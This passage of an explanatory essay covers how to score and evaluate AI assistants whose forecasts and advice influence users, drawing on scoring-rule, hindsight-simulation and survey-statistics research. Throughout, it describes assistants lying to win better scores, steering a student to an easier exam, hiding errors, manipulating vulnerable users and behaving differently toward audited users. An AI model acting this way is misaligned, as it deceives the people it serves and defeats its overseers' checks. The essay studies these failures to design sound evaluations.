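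With three or more possible outcomes, such as letter grades, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors, and the unavoidable error grows with the forecast's influence on the outcome. In 948 random simulated cases with five outcomes under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the real probabilities in straight-line distance, although these were toy cases with much stronger influence than an exam forecast is likely to have. A company that expects its forecasts to reach students should therefore ask for the chance of passing rather than the chance of each grade.

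The assistant could also make conditional forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of many COVID-19 cases that leads to social distancing, which reduces cases and makes the forecast wrong. Forecasting cases separately with and without distancing avoids this problem, provided that the forecast affects cases only through the decision to distance. The assistant could similarly say "40% if you study five hours a week, 80% if you study ten", so that her decision to study more would not make the warning wrong.

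But the assistant could still lie to influence her decision. Hudson explains why with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), adapted here to two study plans. Plan A gives the student a 50% chance of a top mark and plan B gives her 25%. If the assistant reports both honestly, she chooses A, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. If it claims that A offers only 20%, she chooses B, and its expected score improves to 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because she never tries plan A. Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary proper scoring rules do not in general produce correct forecasts in such cases, even when the forecasts are conditional.

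### A separate forecaster and a fixed goal

The simplest response is to stop scoring the assistant on its own predictions. A separate model could read the student's starting test and course record, forecast her chance of passing, and store the number where neither she nor the assistant can see it. The forecast then couldn't encourage or discourage anyone, and the model couldn't send her to a different exam because it would never talk to her. The company would then check whether she and many students like her did better than forecast.

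This protects the forecast, but the assistant could still beat it by steering the student to the easier exam. The company must therefore also have the student write down which exam she wants to pass, and why, before the assistant says anything about exams. If she switches, the original entry stays open and counts as not passed. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, show why the wording of a goal alone is not enough when forecasters can influence events. In one of their examples, employees bet on whether their company will release a product on time, and those who bet against an on-time release gain from sabotaging it.

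Shi and colleagues identify the scoring rules that avoid such temptations by staying consistent with what the person asking for the forecast wants. In the worst case, using these rules with n forecasters requires payments that are larger by a factor proportional to n. Larger payments matter less to a company that trains a model on scores than to one that pays people, but the rules still require someone to specify which outcomes are good.

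*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, considers an adviser who, like the assistant, both recommends an action and predicts its result. According to Hudson's description of their approach, the adviser's reward should rise with the value of the outcome to the person who takes the advice. An assistant rewarded this way gains nothing from an exam that is easy but useless to the student, as long as the reward reflects that it is useless.

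Someone would first have to put a value on each outcome, which is hard. Hudson adds that the approach can fail if the outcome changes what people want or their ability to report it honestly. That would bring back the problem with delayed ratings, because an assistant that persuades the student to be content with the easier exam also changes the answer she gives afterwards. A goal she recorded in January offers some protection, because it makes a later change of mind visible.

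Audits could also help. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models a forecaster that can influence events and a user who can carry out audits. Strictly proper scoring rules do not deter manipulation in this model, but Chan constructs a simple class of rules that does. For the exam, someone could audit by reading the conversation whenever a student's goal changed.

Hudson instead proposes having two forecasters compete. Both predict the same outcome, and each receives its own score minus the other's. Suppose one of them gets the student to take the easier exam. Both can now forecast 95%, and both scores improve equally, so the difference is still zero. Hudson proves that, with suitable rules for choosing between actions, the person asking gets the option she prefers, and that no other kind of joint scoring achieves this. In small computer experiments, the method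 also removed manipulative behavior that a model had already learned. However, the main proof assumes that both forecasters know the real probabilities, and competing versions of one model could share the same mistakes.

Fixing the goal in advance can also penalize good advice. The student may have chosen the harder exam because she misread the course requirements, and a good assistant would tell her. If every change of goal counts as a failure, an assistant trained on the results will learn not to point out such mistakes. The company could let her propose a new goal if she gives a reason, and have someone who knows the course requirements but not the assistant's score decide whether to accept it.

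## Theory: correcting delayed ratings with a sample of records

An exam mark can't show whether a student found the assistant's explanations clear, so a company will probably want her rating as well. Liang and colleagues give the most developed argument for collecting that rating late. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, trains a chatbot on ratings that people give after seeing how things turned out. The method depends on a condition that real delayed ratings often don't meet. But if a company measures how far memory distorts the ratings of a random sample of users, it can correct the average rating for everyone else.

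### Foresight and hindsight

A customer who rates a shopping chatbot straight after talking to it has to guess how her purchase will turn out. Liang and colleagues call the value she expects her foresight value. In simplified notation, let z be her state of mind after the conversation, s the true state of the world (such as which televisions have 8K resolution), and U(s, z) the benefit she can expect if the world is s and she acts on z. Then

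foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from her own beliefs, b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from a model of the world, P(s | w)

Here w is the information the world model uses, and Liang and colleagues leave the conversation out of w. The customer's state of mind appears in both values because the chatbot's advice should affect what she buys. But in the foresight value, her state of mind also determines what she expects to get, so the chatbot can raise her rating by making her too optimistic.

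Suppose a television with 8K resolution is worth 1 to her and one without it is worth −1. According to the product data, one model has a 10% chance of having 8K, but the chatbot persuades her that the chance is 90%, and she buys that model. Her foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. A more convincing lie would raise the foresight value and leave the hindsight value unchanged.

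Giving thousands of people bad advice and waiting for the results would be slow and unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate the purchase and its outcome, and they show the rater the outcome before asking for a rating.

They tested this with chatbots that advised on products, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot recommended one or more of three options, which differed in price and in eight features. The chatbot had information on all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose choice lacked the feature she required scored −1. If her choice had the feature, her score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

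In the shopping setting, a small model, Llama-2-7B, was trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. After training on immediate ratings, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' average score was −0.71. With hindsight simulation, satisfaction was 0.41 and the score was 0.18. The score was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately than the much larger model used in the main experiment. In the restaurant and course settings too, training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied but worse off, while hindsight simulation left them better off.

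The customers in these experiments were language models. As a check, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shops, and the simulated customer agreed with the majority every time. Ten pairs are too few to rule out occasional disagreement.

They also ran an experiment with 200 people, each of whom shopped with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the returns gave the regret rate.

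| How the chatbot was trained | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | Customer's score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight simulation | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. Afterwards, they rated the one trained on immediate ratings a full point lower. This is good evidence that people change their ratings when they learn a plain fact about a purchase. It isn't evidence about memory, because the session took about five minutes, while the student has to look back over ten weeks.

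### The independence condition

Hindsight simulation works only if the outcome shown to the customer does not depend on what the chatbot said, except through the choice she made. In symbols,

P(outcome shown | choice, conversation) = P(outcome shown | choice)

The chatbot may affect the outcome by persuading her to buy a different television, which is its job. But once she has bought one, nothing the chatbot says can change whether it has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues meet this condition by keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The world model can still make mistakes, but the chatbot's statements can't cause them, so the chatbot has no incentive to try.

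Even an independent outcome can leave out something important. In one failure case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight simulation told her that only the $950 model did, and she bought it. This training showed raters the outcome only for the product they had chosen. The racks were adjustable, so the outcome gave her no reason to complain, and it did not show that she had overpaid by $180.

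The student's delayed rating depends partly on her mark, which the university sets and the assistant can't change. The rest depends on her memory of the eight weeks, which the assistant's weekly messages may have distorted. If so, waiting has replaced a forecast with a memory, and the assistant could influence both.

A record helps only as far as it replaces such a memory with something the assistant could not change. Her dated rating of 3 from week four can replace her memory of how useful the plan seemed, provided that separate software asked the question. An unedited log can replace her memory of who noticed a mistake first. Neither record shows how hard she would have worked without a plan, so she still has to guess.

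Liang and colleagues also prove that, for an idealised rater, the error from not having seen the whole outcome shrinks by a constant factor with each further period. If each week's benefits count for 90% as much as the previous week's, 81% of the total is still to come after two weeks, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. A company should therefore wait as long as it can if the rater sees everything that has happened so far, as the proof assumes, but a student in week twenty has forgotten much of it. At some point waiting probably does more harm than good, and the memory experiments can't show when, because none of them involved weeks of help from an assistant.

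An earlier paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), studies raters who see only part of what happened. In one example, an assistant installs software and hides the error messages, so the user may assume that the installation worked. The paper considers assistants that earn the best possible ratings without doing the best possible work. It proves that, if what happens fully determines what the rater sees, such an assistant must make its work look better than it is (deceptive inflation), sacrifice some real value to make a good impression (overjustification), or do both. A long progress report at the end of every session could be an example of either.

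Lang and colleagues assume that the assistant cannot tell the rater what happened. They mention but do not address the case of an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures her that they are growing. An assistant that writes the student a summary of her progress can mislead her in the same way, so their proof does not cover the influence on memory that matters most for delayed ratings.

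### Correcting the average

Collecting good records for every user would be expensive, but a company that only wants a correct average can manage with a sample.

1. N users give only a delayed rating.
2. In a separate random sample, n users give a delayed rating and then an anchored rating, which they give with the records in front of them or which the company computes from the records.
3. For each of these n users, the company subtracts the anchored rating from the delayed one to get the recall gap.
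4. It subtracts the average gap from the average delayed rating of the N users.

corrected mean = mean delayed rating − mean recall gap

variance of the corrected mean = s_R²/N + s_d²/n

Here s_R is the standard deviation of the delayed ratings and s_d is that of the recall gaps. The two terms add because the samples contain different people. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

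Suppose a company compares assistants A and B:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean delayed rating | 4.2 | 4.0 | +0.2 |
| Mean recall gap | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| Corrected mean | 3.6 | 3.9 | −0.3 |

For each assistant, let N = 10,000, n = 400, s_R = 1.2 and s_d = 1.0. The variance of each corrected mean is 0.00014 + 0.0025, so its standard error is about 0.05. The difference of −0.3 has a standard error of about 0.07 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.44 to −0.16. B is clearly better, although A had the higher delayed ratings.

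The order reverses because memory inflates A's ratings by half a point more than B's, which is more than A's apparent lead. If both assistants had a gap of 0.6, the corrected means would be 3.6 and 3.4, and A would still lead by 0.2. A larger survey would not have revealed the difference in distortion. With 10,000 delayed ratings of each assistant, the confidence interval for A's lead runs from 0.17 to 0.23, and a million ratings would only narrow it around the wrong value.

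The company therefore has to measure the gap separately for each assistant, because subtracting the same gap from both cannot change their order. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) make the same point about using cheap language models to score chatbots. They used one version of a chatbot to learn how to convert the cheap scores into those of a more trusted rater, then checked the conversion on four other versions, using a small sample of the trusted rater's scores for each. The conversion worked for three of them but overstated the average score of the fourth, a deliberately unhelpful version, by 0.31. The experiment shows that such a check can expose a bias specific to one assistant, but because the trusted rater was also a model (GPT-5), it does not show that the trusted scores measure what people gain.

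### Whether the delayed ratings add anything

Statisticians have long combined many cheap measurements with a few accurate ones. *Choosing good subsamples for regression modelling* (2022) traces the approach back to at least 1938 and describes its use in health research, where reviewers check error-prone patient records against the charts for only some patients. Tenenbein's double sampling, from the early 1970s, is the closest match to the design above. One group of cases gets both a fallible and a true classification, and another gets only the fallible one, as *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013) explains in connection with a survey of American farms. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that Tenenbein also worked out the two sample sizes from cost and precision.

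Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a machine-learning model's predictions as the easily collected measurement. Their formula for an average is the one above, which they identify as the "difference estimator" of survey statistics. The basic version requires both samples to come from the same population, but the predictions can have any amount of bias. A delayed rating can take the place of the prediction.

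The correction removes bias even when the delayed ratings are poor, but poor ratings add little precision. The company could instead average the 400 anchored ratings and ignore the other 10,000 users. If the anchored ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, that average has a standard error of 0.050. The corrected mean has a standard error of 0.051, so using the delayed ratings makes the estimate very slightly less precise.

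The company can avoid this by giving the delayed ratings less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out a version with an adjustable weight λ:

corrected mean = λ × (mean delayed rating of the N users) + mean of (anchored rating − λ × delayed rating) for the n users

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 uses only the anchored ratings. Any weight chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and the best weight never gives a larger standard error than the anchored ratings alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.48, which lowers the standard error to 0.040. Without the delayed ratings, the company would need about 610 anchored ratings to match this, roughly 210 more than it needs with them.

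Correcting an AI model's ratings doesn't always save human work either. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of estimating how often a model answers test questions correctly. People can check a random sample of its answers, or measure an AI judge's error rates and use them to correct the judge's verdicts. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, using the judge saved human work for only 6 of 56 pairs of judge and tested model, even under favourable assumptions, and it saved none on a test with images.

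A judge can be right most of the time and still not reduce the number of human checks needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human checks as not using it. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that approved every answer would have done nearly as well. Choi and colleagues use a correction that divides by the difference between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. A lenient judge makes that difference small, which magnifies every error. The weighted formula avoids that division, but the company would still learn little from thousands of delayed ratings if nearly all users gave a 4 or 5 whatever their records showed.

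### How many anchored ratings to collect

Let c_R be the cost of a delayed rating and c_A the full cost of a user in the anchored sample. With a fixed budget, the company gets the lowest variance when another dollar would reduce it equally in either sample. That happens when

n/N = (s_d/s_R) × √(c_R/c_A)

If a delayed rating costs $0.10 and an anchored case costs $10, the best ratio of anchored cases to delayed ratings is (1.0/1.2) × √0.01 ≈ 0.083, or about one for every twelve. The company in the example used one for every 25 and spent $5,000 on each assistant. At the best ratio, the same money would buy about 5,360 delayed ratings and 446 anchored cases, and the standard error would fall only from 0.051 to 0.050.

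Missing the best ratio by a factor of two therefore hardly matters, but collecting far too few anchored cases does. If the company spent the $5,000 on 45,000 delayed ratings and only 50 anchored cases, the standard error would be 0.14, and the company could no longer be confident that B was better than A.

Other designs lead to similar rules. *Combining multiple observational data sources to estimate causal effects* (2018) also finds that the sizes of the main and validation samples should be inversely proportional to the square roots of their costs. In Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, every case gets the cheap rating and a random share of them also gets the expensive one, so the formula for the best share is different. They also give a limit on the average squared gap between the two ratings, above which the cheap rating isn't worth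 buying if it is used at full weight. With the costs above, the company should collect only anchored ratings if that gap is more than about 99% of the variance of the anchored ratings. When the anchored ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, the example is just over the limit, even if the company first subtracts the average gap from every delayed rating.

If the company divides its users into groups, such as light and heavy users, sampling each group in proportion to its size is usually safest. When Choi and colleagues simulated checking 200 answers from groups of very unequal size, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points with equal numbers from each group and 2.5 with proportional numbers. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports that a more elaborate way of distributing the human checks lowered the error for each system but made evaluators more likely to pick the wrong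 system as the best. A company choosing between A and B should therefore design its sample to estimate the difference between them, rather than each average separately.

### When the correction fails

The corrected mean estimates what the average anchored rating would have been if all users had given one. It is wrong if the sampled users differ from the rest or if their anchored ratings are wrong.

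An assistant that can tell who is in the sample could treat those users differently. Suppose A inflates most users' memories by 0.6 points but sampled users' memories by only 0.1. The company would calculate a corrected mean of 4.1 instead of 3.6. The safest precaution is to keep logs for everyone and draw the sample only after the delayed ratings are in, when the assistant can no longer react. This isn't possible with momentary reports, because someone has to collect them during the eight weeks.

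The company can also compare the delayed ratings of the two samples. Their averages should be close, since chance alone would produce a difference of only about 0.06. In the case just described, the sampled users would average 3.7 and the others 4.2, a gap large enough to reveal the assistant's behavior. The same comparison can show whether rating their sessions changed how the sampled users remembered them.

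This kind of targeting has occurred in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the others.

A random sample of 400 users would include about eight such people. If the assistant raised only their delayed ratings, by two points each, the average gap would be 0.04, which is less than the standard error. The correction would still be right on average, but the company could easily overlook serious manipulation of a few people. It should therefore examine the largest individual gaps as well as the average.

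Refusals cause a similar error when they depend on the gap. If 30% of the sampled users withhold their records, with an average gap of 1.0 against 0.43 for the rest, the company will subtract 0.43 instead of 0.6 and rate A too highly. If it makes no assumptions about the missing users, their anchored ratings could lie anywhere from 1 to 5, so the sample's average could fall anywhere in a range 1.2 points wide (0.3 × 4), four times the difference between A and B. Asking for permission before assigning users to an assistant would at least stop the assistant from affecting who agrees, although people could still drop out later.

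The recall gap must also exclude legitimate changes of mind. The student raised her rating from 3 to 5 partly because the exam covered regression, and subtracting two points would discard that information. Suppose half of A's gap of 0.6 reflects what users learned from their results, while all of B's gap is distortion. Only the other 0.3 should then be subtracted from A's mean, which gives 3.9, the same as B's corrected mean, so the apparent reversal is a tie.

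The company could address this by taking both ratings after the exam. The student would first rate the assistant from memory, then read her dated session ratings and the log, and rate it again. She would know her mark both times, so the mark alone could not explain a change. However, she might stay close to her first answer, which would make the gap look too small. Outcome bias would also remain in both ratings.

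The correction also cannot remove an influence that affects both ratings. If A's flattery raises its session ratings by 0.4 and the company computes the anchored ratings from them, the 0.4 stays in A's corrected mean, which is 3.6 but should be 3.2. The company can reduce this influence by waiting some hours after each session to ask the student, as suggested earlier, and by asking about things the student can check.

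### Audits and rewards

So far, the company has used the records only to find out how well an assistant did. Using them to train the assistant is harder. The corrected mean can't serve as a reward because training needs a score for each conversation, and subtracting 0.6 from every score leaves the assistant favouring the same answers as before. The company would need either an anchored rating for every conversation it trained on or a model that predicted the gap for each one, and the assistant could learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

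Rewarding anchored ratings would also give the assistant a reason to influence the records by timing its praise, asking leading questions or steering the student towards an easier exam. The company could then no longer rely on the records as a check, because a high anchored rating could come from good help or from influenced records.

An audit can become a mild form of training if the company repeats it often enough. Suppose the company tests 50 equally good versions of an assistant, each with a standard error of 0.05, and releases the one with the highest corrected mean. By chance alone, the winner will look about 0.11 points better than it is. If some versions influence the records, this selection will favour them too. Testing the winner on a fresh sample removes the error due to chance, but correcting for the influence requires a different kind of record, such as a test the assistant has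 never seen.

The company could still train on delayed ratings and reserve the records for deciding when to stop. Suppose a round of training raises the average delayed rating from 4.0 to 4.3 while the average anchored rating stays at 3.9. The recall gap has grown from 0.1 to 0.4, so the assistant has probably learned to change what users remember without helping them more. The company should go back to the earlier version and look for the cause. If the reward instead penalized large gaps, the assistant could reduce the gap by raising the anchored ratings without helping users more.
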